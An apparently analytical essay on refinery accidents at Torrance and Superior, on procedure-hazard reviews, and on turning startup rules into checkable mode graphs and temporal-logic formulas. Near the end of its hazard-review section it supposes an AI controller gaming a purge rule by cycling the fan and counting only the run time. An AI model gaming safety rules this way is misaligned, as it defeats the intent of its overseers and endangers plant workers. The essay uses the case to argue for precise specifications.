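On February 18, 2015, a pollution-control device exploded at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, while the unit it served was on standby. On April 26, 2018, two vessels exploded at Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, four hours into a planned shutdown. Both explosions happened in fluid catalytic crackers, which hold air and flammable hydrocarbon in connected vessels. Gas leaked through closed valves in both accidents, whereas at Martinez diesel had flowed the wrong way through an open valve.

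Neither explosion killed anyone, but both could have released hydrofluoric acid, which is highly toxic. At Torrance, debris landed within a few feet of tanks of the acid. At Superior, debris punctured an asphalt tank that was farther from the explosion than the acid tank was.

### How a catalytic cracker works

A catalytic cracker breaks the large molecules of heavy oil into smaller ones, mainly to make gasoline. The catalyst that speeds up the reaction is a fine powder of clay and aluminum oxide. When enough gas flows upward through the powder, the powder becomes fluidized, meaning it flows and exerts pressure much like a liquid.

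The oil meets hot catalyst in a vertical pipe called the riser, where the oil vaporizes and cracks. The mixture enters the reactor, where the catalyst drops out of the vapor. The vapor continues to a distillation column called the main column. The catalyst is now coated with coke, a solid residue that makes it less effective. It falls through a standpipe into the regenerator, where air burns off the coke at about 1,300°F, and the hot catalyst returns to the riser.

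The reactor and main column therefore contain hydrocarbon, and the regenerator contains air. Two slide valves, each a metal plate that moves across an opening, control the flow of catalyst between the two sides. CSB's *FCC Unit Explosion and Asphalt Fire at Husky Superior Refinery* (2022) explains that these valves leak gas even when new, because their parts need small gaps to expand as they heat. Crackers of this type have no valve between the reactor and the main column.

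In normal running, the catalyst standing above the valve helps keep air out of the reactor. The pressure difference across the valve is

ΔP = P(reactor) + h − P(regenerator),

where h is the pressure that the fluidized catalyst adds. Measurements at Superior in 2015 put the regenerator 3 psi above the reactor and h at about 9 psi, so ΔP was 6 psi and everything flowed down toward the regenerator. But catalyst stops behaving like a liquid within minutes when gas stops blowing through it. Then h falls toward zero, ΔP becomes about −3 psi, and air flows up through the valve and between the grains into the reactor.

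For startup, standby and shutdown, refineries therefore usually rely on a different barrier. They feed steam into the reactor until its pressure is higher than the pressure on either side:

P(reactor) > P(regenerator) and P(reactor) > P(main column).

Any leak then carries steam outward, which keeps the air and the hydrocarbon apart. This steam barrier lasts only while the steam flows and the pressures stay in that order.

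### Torrance: two days in Safe Park

The trouble at Torrance began with the expander, a turbine that runs on exhaust gas from the regenerator and helps power the air blower. CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes how catalyst built up on the expander's blades and made it vibrate. At 12:50 p.m. on Monday, February 16, the vibration reached its limit, and the control system automatically put the cracker into standby, which ExxonMobil called Safe Park. The system closed both slide valves, stopped the oil feed and the blower, and sent steam into the riser.

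Hydrocarbon kept circulating in the main column, and the electrostatic precipitator stayed on. The precipitator uses electrically charged plates to remove catalyst dust from the regenerator's exhaust, and these plates spark in normal use.

Six years of abrasive flow had worn away about 16 square inches of one slide valve, so it could no longer hold back catalyst. Nine minutes after the valve closed, the catalyst in the reactor had fallen below the lowest level sensor, leaving steam as the only effective barrier.

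Operators tried four times to restart the expander, and managers then decided to open it for inspection. The piping did not allow the isolation that company rules required. In 2012 the refinery had approved a "variance", a written exception to the rules, for the same problem. The variance called for closed slide valves and at least 2,000 pounds of steam an hour to the reactor. In 2015 one manager took the old variance to five others individually for approval, and none of them checked whether the cracker was in the same condition as in 2012.

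On Wednesday morning, workers went to insert a metal plate into a pipe joint they had opened near the expander, but steam from the reactor was leaking through the worn valve and blowing out of the joint. A manager wrote in notes that morning, "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" The work went ahead anyway. A supervisor had the steam to the riser cut from about 20,000 pounds an hour to 7,500 by 7:16 a.m. so that the workers could reach the joint safely.

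That lowered the reactor's pressure below the main column's. The column's pressure was about twice what it had been in 2012, because a worn heat exchanger was leaking naphtha, a light hydrocarbon, into it. Hydrocarbon flowed back from the column through the reactor and the valve into the air side of the cracker.

At 8:07 a supervisor's personal gas alarm went off, and by about 8:40 several more had sounded. Operators evacuated the area and raised the riser steam to 35,000 pounds an hour, but hydrocarbon was already flowing toward the precipitator, which exploded at 8:48. Four contractors sought first aid for injuries from running away. The refinery ran at limited capacity for more than a year, which cost California motorists an estimated $2.4 billion in higher gasoline prices, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*.

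### The limits ExxonMobil had for standby

ExxonMobil had one procedure for entering Safe Park and another for leaving it, but none for operating in it. It had set no safe operating limits for that mode and no conditions that would require a full shutdown. The variance was the closest substitute, and the cracker met both of the variance's conditions when the hydrocarbon began to flow back.

| Barrier | Condition in the variance | State after the steam cut | Better measurement, according to CSB |
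|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst above the slide valve | Valve closed | Valve closed, but no catalyst above it | Catalyst level, or the pressure it exerts |
| Steam in the reactor | At least 2,000 pounds an hour | About 18,000 pounds an hour from all sources, but too little pressure | Reactor pressure minus main column pressure |

Steam flow is a poor measure of pressure, because the same flow produces less pressure when the valve below is leaking. ExxonMobil had never calculated whether 2,000 pounds an hour was enough. One operator told CSB that he had asked whether the figure should be much higher, and that his supervisor had replied that the engineers had looked at it.

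The 2012 job made the variance look safer than it was. Riser steam was about 7,000 pounds an hour then, slightly less than in 2015, and nothing went wrong. But in 2012 some catalyst had stayed above the valve. Engineers had confirmed this by rearranging the formula for ΔP:

h = ΔP − (P(reactor) − P(regenerator)).

The result was about 5 psi in 2012. The same instruments would have given about zero in 2015, but managers did not look at the valve's pressure reading while preparing to open the expander. The other half of the check was impossible because the main column's sensors could not show whether its pressure was above or below the reactor's. Even for 2012, the CSB could not determine whether the steam barrier had held.

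In its 2017 report, the CSB described catalyst above a closed valve as a plug that keeps the gases apart. In its 2022 report, after talking to several companies that license cracker designs, it called the common term "catalyst seal" a misnomer because gas always passes between the grains. The later view fits the physics better. The catalyst at Torrance in 2012 probably slowed any leak, which may have been enough for a short job, but only the pressures determine which way gas flows.

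Other safeguards at Torrance also suited normal running better than standby. In 2006 a hazard review recommended sensors that would shut off the precipitator if flammable vapor approached. ExxonMobil installed carbon monoxide detectors, reasoning that any hydrocarbon passing through the hot regenerator would partly burn and produce carbon monoxide. In Safe Park the regenerator was too cool to burn the hydrocarbon, which reached the precipitator without setting off the detectors.

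The company's review of slide valve wear likewise considered only normal running, and it found a financial consequence but no safety consequence. The company's routine test moved the valve partway, which showed that the valve could move but not that it could hold back catalyst.

### Superior: air on the hydrocarbon side

Operators at Superior knew about the Torrance explosion, and managers had told them repeatedly not to hesitate to turn off the precipitator. The operator at the control board turned it off at about 5:30 a.m., near the start of the shutdown. He stopped the oil feed at about 5:40 and closed the slide valves over the next eight minutes. One valve still showed 2 percent open, so two colleagues tightened it by hand. But erosion had opened a path through this valve, as at Torrance, and by 6:16 the reactor's catalyst reading was zero.

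The shutdown procedure told operators to keep the regenerator at a higher pressure than the reactor. UOP, the company that licensed the cracker's design, recommended the opposite. The regenerator's pressure stayed 3 to 10 psi above the reactor's until about 9 a.m. and was also higher for most of the last hour. Air passed through the worn valve into the reactor and continued with the steam into the main column. Coolers at the top of the column condensed the steam to water but left the air as gas. A compressor pushed the air into the gas concentration unit, which separates light hydrocarbons such as propane.

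Signs of the leak appeared elsewhere in the refinery. Before 8 a.m., the excess oxygen in four boilers rose from its usual 3 percent to as much as 6 percent. The boilers burned gas from several units, including the cracker, and the CSB concluded that the shutdown was the likely cause. The boiler operator called a technician to check the oxygen analyzers, but the readings had settled by 8:30, and nobody connected them with the cracker.

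Operators had shut down the main air blower and were waiting for the regenerator to cool, but a smaller blower was still running. At about 9 a.m., they began venting a vessel in the gas concentration unit. The falling pressure closed a valve that had been letting gas out to the boilers, so more of the incoming air stayed in the unit.

A small air leak could have made the gases in the unit flammable. They could burn only if they contained more than about 11 percent oxygen, and CSB calculated that 0.2 percent of the air blown into the regenerator over the four hours could have brought them to that level. If earlier venting had removed the air that leaked in first, 1.4 percent of the air blown in during the final hour would still have been enough. Iron sulfide deposits, which heat up when exposed to oxygen, probably ignited the mixture.

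The two vessels exploded at about 9:58 a.m. They were made of an old grade of steel that shattered instead of tearing, and more than 100 fragments flew as far as 1,200 feet. The punctured tank spilled about 17,000 barrels of hot asphalt, which caught fire around noon and burned until evening. Thirty-six workers sought medical attention, the city evacuated 2,507 residents, and the property damage was about $550 million. Many workers were on a scheduled break, some of them in blast-resistant buildings. The refinery had begun requiring blast-resistant trailers for contractors in 2013, following the CSB's advice to the industry after the Texas City explosion.

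### What the procedure left out

Husky had bought the refinery less than six months before the explosion, according to CSB's *Final Report into 2018 Husky Superior Refinery Explosion and Asphalt Fire* (2022). The gaps in the shutdown procedure were much older. The refinery had kept UOP's guidance on file since about 1960 and also had the 2016 edition. Operations staff recertified the procedure every year, but engineers had not done a technical review of it for at least 25 years.

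The most serious omission from Husky's procedure was the steam barrier. Employees told CSB that they injected steam to clear oil out of the riser, and the procedure called for reducing it afterward. Even with a correct procedure, they would have needed better instruments, which UOP's original design had specified. UOP recommends keeping the regenerator about 2 psi below the reactor, but the gauge comparing the two pressures could not read below zero, and the reactor had no pressure gauge of its own.

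The procedure also did not include a step to purge the main column with a gas that will not condense, such as natural gas, which would have carried any air out to the flare. Superior had piping that could have supplied the gas.

UOP also advised stopping the compressor soon after shutting off the oil feed. Superior kept one running to control the column's pressure and to reduce flaring, which environmental rules discouraged. Most crackers use centrifugal compressors, which become unstable at low flow, so operators usually have to stop them early. But Superior's piston compressors could run at low flow for hours.

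After the explosion, the trade association American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers surveyed refiners about how they operate crackers safely. Most expected slide valves to close on demand but not to seal against gas, and they relied on pressure and an inert gas such as steam to deal with leaks. Some refineries also measure oxygen at the top of the main column, often aiming for less than 2 percent, but this practice is not yet widespread. Some crackers have a second slide valve that closes only on standby, which may spare it the wear of daily use. Based on the survey, CSB warned that other refineries may have gaps in knowledge.

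Superior's hazard studies missed the problem because they examined normal running. A 2016 study identified 39 ways in which flow through the cracker could reverse, none of them during startup or shutdown. For most of the 39, it listed automatic closing of the slide valves as the main protection.

### One barrier, two directions

| | Torrance | Superior |
|---|---|---|
| Operating mode | Standby, for almost two days | Planned shutdown, for about four hours |
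| Pressures, highest first | Main column, reactor, regenerator | Regenerator, reactor, main column |
| What leaked | Hydrocarbon into the air side | Air into the hydrocarbon side |
| Where it ignited | In the precipitator, from sparks | In the gas concentration unit, probably from iron sulfide |
| What staff relied on | A closed valve and a minimum steam flow | A closed valve and higher pressure in the regenerator |

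Superior's staff had learned part of the lesson from Torrance. To prevent a reversal like the one there, the board operator kept the main column's pressure below the regenerator's, so hydrocarbon could not flow back into the regenerator. But lowering the column's pressure also made it easier for air to flow from the regenerator toward the column. If only a leaky valve separates two gases, any difference in pressure pushes one into the other, and operators cannot hold the pressures exactly equal. Steam between the two gases, at a higher pressure than both, keeps them apart.

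A cracker purged with gas still needs the steam barrier. In 1994, operators at Conoco's refinery near Lake Charles, Louisiana, were using natural gas to maintain pressure in a cracker's main column. The gas flowed into the air side and exploded in the precipitator, killing one person and injuring nine. Purge gas protects the column from air, but if the reactor's pressure is too low, the gas also supplies fuel for an explosion on the air side.

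The two accidents also show why limits have to change with the mode. At Superior, a regenerator pressure 3 psi above the reactor's was normal while catalyst was circulating. During the shutdown, a difference of 3 psi or more drove air into the hydrocarbon. A single permitted range from −2 to +3 psi would cover the correct settings for both modes, but it would let operators keep the regenerator up to 3 psi above the reactor during a shutdown, when the reactor should be at the higher pressure. This example is based on Superior's settings and UOP's advice.

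| Mode | Barrier | Limit to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Normal running | Fluidized catalyst above the slide valves | At least 2 psi across each valve |
| Standby, or shutdown before isolation | Steam in the reactor | Reactor about 2 psi above the regenerator, and also above the main column |
| Isolated for maintenance | Metal plate between the reactor and main column | Plate confirmed in place |

The order of the changeover also matters. In UOP's current sequence, operators establish the steam barrier while catalyst is still circulating and close the slide valves later, so the new barrier is working before they give up the old one.

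### When stopping is not enough

Stopping the feed is often the right response to trouble, and it would have prevented the overflow at Texas City. But a cracker on standby still contains hydrocarbon and needs a constant supply of steam to keep that hydrocarbon away from air. At Torrance, the automatic shutdown protected the expander from vibration by putting the whole cracker into a mode with no defined safe operating limits. Waiting also gives material from a small leak time to accumulate, as it did at Superior while operators waited for the regenerator to cool.

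ExxonMobil's staff had reasons to stay in Safe Park. Restarting from standby is faster than restarting after a full shutdown, and they believed a full shutdown could expose workers to greater hazards. The explosion at Superior three years later showed this concern was reasonable. Yet nobody at Torrance compared the risk of shutting down with the risk of staying on standby without the catalyst barrier.

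The cracker had been in Safe Park for more than 40 hours without an explosion when operators reduced the steam for maintenance. If they had kept the steam high and the pipe joint closed, they might have had time for an orderly shutdown. A rule for standby therefore has to cover what people may do during it, including whether they may open equipment or reduce the steam. An AI controller whose fallback is to stop and wait would need the same limits, along with a next step if the barrier fails.

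For a cracker, that next step cannot simply be to turn off the precipitator once gas is approaching, because some industry references cited by CSB indicate that a precipitator may contain ignition sources for hours after it loses power. Turning it off on entering standby is safer. CSB reports that Torrance's new owner has changed the controls to cut the precipitator's power whenever the main air blower stops, so the protection no longer depends on detecting hydrocarbon. The refinery also now has a Safe Park procedure. According to CSB (2021), ExxonMobil has met a recommendation to provide written procedures for every mode of its US crackers, including standby.

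The plans for rebuilding the cracker at Superior included a gauge that reads from about −5 to +7 psi, a separate pressure sensor for the reactor and an automatic system to keep the reactor's pressure above the regenerator's. Operators could then measure the steam barrier directly instead of inferring it from a closed valve.

In every mode, including standby, a named barrier with its own measured limits must separate air from hydrocarbon.

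## Reviewing a procedure step by step: ExxonMobil's hazard study of transient operations

Superior's hazard studies missed reverse flow during startup and shutdown, as often happens when a team works from drawings of the equipment. A team can instead go through the startup procedure and ask, at each step, what would happen if somebody got it wrong. By 2008 ExxonMobil was doing this at its refineries and chemical plants and called it Transient Operation HAZOP.

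### Why a review of drawings misses startup

A piping drawing shows how vessels connect but not the order in which people open the valves, so a team reviewing hazards from the drawing usually assumes steady running. Bridges and Marshall (2016), in *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation*, estimate that the usual reviews find only 5 to 10 percent of the accidents that could happen during startup, shutdown and maintenance on running equipment. The paper gives no count to support the estimate. Marshall worked for OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and Bridges is a consultant whose firm leads hazard reviews.

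Their account of Texas City is more persuasive. They say the refinery's team assessed the column in continuous operation and decided that its high-level switch was not critical, because neighboring units would show signs of a level problem and an operator would see the liquid through the sight glass. During startup, however, crews routinely filled the column past the switch, and everyone expected the neighboring units to fluctuate.

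Kentucky inspectors found the same gap in 1993 at an Ashland Oil refinery, where the hazard analysis had covered only normal operation. Operators had lit a heater after a two-week stop without checking the firebox for gas, and the explosion killed one of them. The settlement required Ashland to rewrite its procedures and review what could go wrong at each step.

### The ExxonMobil method

In Chemical Processing, Ostrowski and Keim explain that a conventional HAZOP finds far fewer new hazards after two or three rounds. ExxonMobil therefore requires the version for transient operations after a unit's second round, and also uses it when planning turnarounds.

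The team first chooses which tasks to review. Its leader, the operators and a process engineer list those in which a mistake could suddenly release hazardous material. Ostrowski and Keim recommend two operators, preferably from different shifts, who know how crews really do the work. The full team then reads incident reports and workers' concerns, and adds or removes tasks. The leader also asks about risky practices that nobody has written down. If a task has no procedure, the team records that as a finding.

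Next, the team divides each procedure into sequences of related steps and asks whether a deficiency in each sequence could have serious consequences. If not, someone highlights it and the team moves on. Otherwise, the team asks the same question about every step in the sequence.

For each step that could cause serious harm, the team can draw on 20 guide words. Four of them are:

- Who: is it clear who does the step, and how many people it takes?
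- What: does the procedure give the purpose of these steps, and are any actions missing?
- When: does the timing or order matter, especially if different crews are working on connected equipment?
- How long: does the action, such as a purge, have to last a certain time?

The team also considers whether a written instruction is the best protection or the step needs new equipment. It corrects simple wording problems in red on the procedure and records harder problems on a worksheet for follow-up. Finally, the team walks through the unit for two to four hours, checking details including labels and the layout of valves that operators must use in a particular order.

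### Five steps for lighting a heater

Suppose the heater with the 100-cubic-meter firebox has this startup procedure, invented here as an example:

1. Start oil flow through the tubes.
2. Check that the fuel valve is closed.
3. Purge the firebox.
4. Open the fuel valve and light the burner.
5. Heat the oil to 300°C.

The team decides that mistakes in steps 1 to 4 could burst a tube or explode the firebox, and examines each of them.

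| Deviation | What could happen | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 omitted | The burner heats tubes with no oil flowing, and one bursts | Add an interlock that keeps the fuel valve shut until oil is flowing |
| Step 2 done by the wrong crew | The control room checks a display that shows only the command sent to the valve, while the valve is partly open | Assign the check to the outside operator, at the valve |
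| Step 3 too short | The crew stops after two minutes, leaving pockets of gas | Write "at full air flow for ten unbroken minutes" |
| Step 4 too early | The outside operator opens the fuel valve while the control room is still purging | Add "wait until the control room reports that the purge is complete" |
| Step 4 finished too late | Gas flows for a minute before the operator presses the igniter | Add "if there is no flame within ten seconds, close the fuel valve and return to step 3" |

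The interlock goes on the worksheet because someone has to design and pay for it. The other four are changes of wording. The guide words don't supply the ten-second deadline, so it has to be calculated. If the burner uses 2 cubic meters of gas a minute, a third of a cubic meter enters the firebox in ten seconds. Mixed with air to 10 percent gas, that forms about 3 cubic meters of explosive mixture. After a full minute, there would be 20 cubic meters, enough to fill a fifth of the firebox.

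Passing over step 5 would be a mistake, though the team might reason that heating too fast would crack the brick lining but release nothing. The Martinez tube burst about an hour after the crew relit the furnace, while they were trying to control its temperature. The method depends heavily on these quick judgments, and a highlighter mark does not record the reason for them.

### What 1,200 findings show

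In late 2008 ExxonMobil analyzed about 1,200 findings from 27 completed studies, about 44 per study. By the time of the article, more than 90 percent of its manufacturing sites worldwide had finished applying the method for the first time. Ostrowski and Keim report that the studies led to recommendations for new hardware and software as well as better procedures.

These figures show that a large company could use the method widely, and that teams found things to change in units that had usually already had HAZOPs. They do not show how many accidents the changes prevented, because the article gives no incident rates from before and after, and no comparison with sites that had not yet used the method. A high count of recommendations could mean a thorough team or a bad procedure. The article does not separate recommendations about missing interlocks from those about unclear sentences, or report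 how many the sites carried out.

No independent evaluation appears to have filled that gap. Clarke, writing from an insurer's point of view, recommends step-by-step reviews because so many large losses occur during transitions, but does not compare plants that use them with plants that don't. Such a comparison would need general statistics on startups and shutdowns, and Kerin told Chemical Processing in 2024 that she knew of nobody collecting them.

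Serious accidents are also so rare that the review's effect on them would be hard to measure. Suppose one startup in 500 ends in a serious incident and the review halves that rate. A standard statistical test would need about 23,000 startups with the review and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Smaller deviations would be easier to study. If half of all startups broke a written limit and the review cut that to a quarter, about 55 startups in each group would be enough. The data could come from control-system records like those from Texas City.

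Two later accidents at ExxonMobil sites show where the method could fall short, although we can't tell from them whether it reduced accidents overall. At Torrance in 2015 there was no procedure for operating in Safe Park, a standby mode, so a team reviewing the written procedures would have noticed the gap only if someone had thought of standby as a task. CSB also judged that typical hazard analyses could easily miss one of the causes, a leaking heat exchanger that raised the main column's pressure. After an accident injured four workers at ExxonMobil's Baton Rouge refinery in November 2016, CSB (2017) again called for detailed, accurate written procedures.

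### Asking about omission and order

Reviewing procedures is older than reviewing drawings. According to Bridges and Marshall, the chemical company ICI developed the first HAZOPs in the 1960s by asking what would happen if an operator skipped a step or did it wrong. ICI later expanded these two questions into guide words such as "skip", "part of", "more", "less", "out of sequence" and "other than". Bridges and Marshall recommend the full set of guide words for the most hazardous procedures, the original two questions for less hazardous ones, and open discussion for simple tasks.

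This kind of review assumes that people will make mistakes however good the procedure is. Bridges and Marshall put the chance of an error per task above 1 in 100, rising to as much as 1 in 10 when crews are tired, rushed or out of practice. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in a startup of 20 tasks is 18 percent at an error rate of 1 in 100 and 88 percent at 1 in 10.

The procedure may also be wrong. In one of Bridges and Marshall's examples, from a unit that uses hydrofluoric acid, the written emergency steps for a loss of cooling were to close the feed valves and then stop the feed pump. Pumping against closed valves could damage the pump's seal and start a fire. Operators usually stopped the pump first, so a controller that followed the document exactly would have introduced a hazard that the crew had been avoiding. Bridges and Marshall therefore advise rewriting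 any procedure that is less than 90 percent accurate before reviewing it. Process Improvement Institute's *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2026) likewise lists accurate, up-to-date procedures among the requirements for a good review.

The largest review they describe followed a 1989 disaster that killed 23 workers at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas. Bridges led a team that applied seven guide words to about 700 steps in two and a half weeks of meetings, roughly nine minutes per step. The review led to new interlocks, larger relief valves and the redesign of a few sections. These results are more substantial than a count of findings, but they too are reported by the person who led the work.

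A procedural HAZOP can also produce conditions close to those a controller needs. The conference abstract *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (2013) describes a review that considers missing, delayed and wrongly ordered steps and identifies "permissives", conditions that must be true before a step may begin. For the heater, a completed purge is a permissive for opening the fuel valve.

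### Watching the work

Safety critical task analysis focuses more on how people actually do a job. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020) sets out eight steps, from identifying a site's major hazards to checking whether new safeguards work. Analysts score tasks by the consequences of failure and the amount of human involvement. They then ask operators to walk through the important ones and explain what they do and why.

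The guide words include actions that are too early, too late, too short or in the wrong order, along with failed checks, poor communication and deliberate rule-breaking. The best remedy depends on the cause of the error. If the heater crew forgets to time the purge, a timer will help more than training. If they cut it short because they think ten minutes is excessive, training may help, but an interlock is safer. The Energy Institute suggests mechanical key systems, which the Geismar reboilers lacked, to physically prevent valves from being operated out of order.

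Choosing which tasks to analyze is still a weak point. The Energy Institute warns that analysts often overlook maintenance and testing because many of these tasks have no written procedure. It also warns that rigid scoring can exclude tasks that deserve attention. Clarke says many organizations still do not do the analysis robustly.

### Starting from the controller

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) does not need a procedure. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, what commands each controller can give, and what information it receives. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe, which apply to the heater's fuel valve as follows:

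- The controller does not give a command that is needed, such as closing the valve when the flame goes out.
- It gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, such as opening the valve with no oil flowing.
- It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order, such as opening the valve before the purge is complete.
- It stops an action too soon or continues it too long, such as leaving the valve open for a minute with no flame.

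Analysts then turn each unsafe command into a constraint. The third example becomes "the controller must not open the fuel valve until air has flowed at the full rate for ten unbroken minutes." This is much closer to a specification than a warning in a procedure is, but someone still has to choose the ten-minute figure. In the handbook's aircraft-braking example, the deadline for braking after touchdown is listed as "TBD" (to be determined).

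The handbook also requires analysts to describe the actual condition that makes a command unsafe, and to consider separately why the controller might be mistaken about it. For example, the fuel valve must stay closed while there is gas in the firebox, even if the controller wrongly treats the firebox as clear. Analysts then have to ask what information could correct the mistake. At Martinez, that question would have led analysts to valve B.

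*Using the STAMP Systems-Based Approach to Identify Hazards* (2022), another conference abstract, recommends STPA for transient operations partly because it starts from the control structure instead of procedures or drawings. STPA could therefore have examined standby at Torrance without needing a standby procedure. According to the handbook, the four categories are provably complete, but analysts still have to think of the circumstances in which a command would be dangerous, and they can miss one, as a HAZOP team can.

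### What a machine cannot use

The corrected heater procedure is clear enough for an experienced operator, but a program would need more detail. "Full air flow" needs a meter and a minimum reading. "Unbroken" needs a rule for how to treat a brief dip in the flow or a lost signal. "Return to step 3" has to reset the purge timer. Even the constraints from STPA are usually written as sentences, which engineers must translate into logic before a machine can check them.

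Some of the safeguards also depend on people. In the feed pump example, Bridges and Marshall list the possibility that a field operator will hear liquid passing through a valve that should be closed. They also list operators' training to check bypass valves, a precaution missing from the written step. An AI controller would have neither safeguard unless engineers provided a sensor or an explicit rule. ExxonMobil's "what" guide word calls for a broad objective so that people can adapt when conditions change. This helps a crew, but a machine can't determine from a broad objective which changes are safe.

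Teams also mostly examine one deviation at a time, but the explosion at Institute resulted from several at once. Seven guide words applied to 700 steps give 4,900 possible deviations and about 12 million pairs of deviations in different steps, too many for any team to discuss.

A review covers only the tasks its team chose and the human mistakes the team could imagine. An AI controller trained to start the heater quickly might try something no operator would, such as switching the fan off and on to save power and counting only the minutes it ran toward the purge time. The original instruction, "purge the firebox", does not rule that out.

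## Writing order, timing and mode into a checkable specification

Computer scientists have two main ways to state a rule like the ten-minute purge precisely. A hybrid automaton is a graph of operating modes, with limits for each mode and conditions on each move between modes. Temporal logic expresses rules about order and time as formulas. Once engineers have written a rule in either form, a program can check the plant's readings against it as they arrive.

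### A graph of operating modes

*The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) models a thermostat with two modes, Off and On. In Off, the temperature x falls at a rate of 0.1x, and in On it changes at a rate of 5 − 0.1x. Each mode has an invariant, a limit that must hold while the system is in that mode. x must be at least 18 degrees in Off and at most 22 in On. Each move between modes has a jump condition. The heater may switch on when x is below 19 and off when x is above 21.

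According to *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014), jump conditions determine when a system may change mode, and invariants determine when it must. Starting from 20 degrees, the thermostat cools to 19 after about 0.5 units of time and to 18 after about 1.05. The heater may come on at any moment between those two times, so a controller can look for the best one, but it must act before the temperature falls below 18.

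The fired heater with the 100-cubic-meter firebox needs four modes and a clock.

| Mode | Limits in this mode | Next mode | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Fuel valve closed | Purging | Oil flowing and fan at full rate; the clock starts from zero |
| Purging | Fuel valve closed, oil flowing, fan at full rate | Lighting | Clock at 10 minutes or more; the clock restarts |
| Lighting | Oil flowing, fan running, clock at 10 seconds or less | Firing | Flame detected |
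| Firing | Flame present, oil flowing, fan running | Off | None |

If the heater does not meet any one of the limits, it must return to Off and close its fuel valve. After a failed lighting attempt, it must therefore complete a full purge before trying again.

Henzinger distinguishes a clock, which always advances, from a stopwatch, which can pause and so add up separate periods. The purge needs a clock that resets to zero whenever the fan slows. A stopwatch would let a controller reach ten minutes by adding up shorter purges, even if gas leaked in between them.

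Each mode now has its own operating envelope. A limit can also link two readings. For example, it can require the firing rate to stay below a set multiple of the oil flow, which rules out full fire with no flow. Henzinger's automata also contain equations for how the readings change within each mode. Engineers can leave these out of a specification because they describe the plant rather than what a controller may do to it.

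### Adding time to logic

Ordinary logic combines statements such as "the feed valve is open" using "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" (written →). Temporal logic adds operators that refer to other times.

| Operator | Usual symbol | True at a given moment if |
|---|---|---|
| always A | G A | A is true then and at every later moment |
| within T, A | F[0,T] A | A is true at some moment in the next T minutes |
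| once A | O A | A is true then or was true at some earlier moment |
| throughout the last T, A | H[0,T] A | A has been true for the whole of the last T minutes |
| A since B | A S B | B was true at some moment, and A has been true ever since |
| previously A | Y A | A was true at the previous reading |
| A starts | ↑A | A is true then but was not true at the previous reading |

The purge rule becomes:

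always (fuel opens → previously (throughout the last 10 minutes (air at full rate and fuel valve closed)))

The formula needs the word "previously" because the fuel valve is no longer closed at the moment it opens. Without that word, no purge, however long, would satisfy the formula, and the heater could never start. Engineers therefore need to test a formula on known good startups as well as bad ones.

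Most plant readings are numbers, which signal temporal logic handles directly. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced this logic in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* for quantities that vary continuously. Its basic statements compare a quantity calculated from the readings with a constant, as in "pressure > 30".

This logic can also give a numerical margin, called robustness. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) describes a software tool that turns formulas into monitors and calculates this margin. One of its examples requires a signal to stay at or below 1.1. A run that peaks 0.048 below the limit has a margin of +0.048, and one that peaks 0.198 above it has a margin of −0.198. The margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins, and the margin of "A or B" is the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "within T" takes the largest in the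 next T minutes.

Suppose a catalytic cracker on standby must keep its reactor pressure at least 2 psi above the regenerator's and higher than the main column's. If the differences are 3 psi and 0.4 psi, the margins are 1 psi and 0.4 psi, and the margin for the whole rule is the smaller of the two, 0.4 psi. Operators would see this margin shrink before the barrier failed.

The margin is harder to interpret when a rule combines different quantities. A margin of 1 psi and a margin of 1 degree count as equal unless engineers rescale them, and a valve that is either open or closed has no natural distance from its limit. The margin also doesn't measure the probability of a violation, so a wide margin on a fast-moving pressure may be less safe than a narrow one on a slow-moving temperature.

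### A formula for each kind of requirement

For the residue treater at Institute, solvent and heat must come before feed. Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, writes "a before b" as always (b → once a). Applied to the treater, that would be always (feed → once clean sample). This is too weak, because a clean sample from last month would satisfy it forever. "Since" closes the gap:

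always (feed starts → level ≥ L and previously ((no feed) since (clean sample)))

always (feed → pump circulating and temperature ≥ T_min)

The first formula applies when the valve opens, and the second applies while it stays open. The first also requires a new sample after every pause in feeding. The new sample may be unnecessary in a hot vessel where the methomyl has already decomposed, but engineers would have to write that exception down.

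Texas City needs a timed response, in which one event must follow another before a deadline:

always (feed starts → within T (outflow ≥ q))

When the feed starts, a monitor cannot yet determine whether outflow will follow within T minutes. Yamaguchi and colleagues rewrite such rules to look backward. If the feed started exactly T minutes ago, there must have been outflow at some moment in the last T minutes. This check needs only a finite stretch of history and no prediction, which is why *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses only formulas about the past. But the monitor reports a failure only once the deadline has passed, so T has to be short enough to leave time to stop the feed.

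A brief trickle would also satisfy the formula. Maler and Ničković give a pattern that prevents this by requiring a signal to settle within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay settled for at least 300. For the column, outflow would have to begin within T minutes and continue for, say, ten. Opening the outlet for three minutes, as the operator at Texas City did shortly before the feed resumed, would not be enough.

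Pauses in the feed are harder to handle. The standard temporal operators, which *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) describes as background, measure clock time, so time with the feed off still counts toward the deadline. Engineers can instead have the control system run a timer that advances only while feed enters without outflow, and set an upper limit on its value.

The other Texas City rule limits an accumulated quantity. With F the feed, O the outflow and M₀ the amount already in the column, the surplus at time t is

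M(t) = M₀ + ∫₀ᵗ (F − O) dt,

and the rule is always (M ≤ M_max). A basic statement in signal temporal logic uses only readings from a single moment, so it cannot contain the integral. The control system has to calculate M and supply it as one more reading.

For the crackers at Torrance and Superior, the limit depends on the mode:

always (standby → P_reactor − P_regenerator ≥ 2 psi and P_reactor > P_column)

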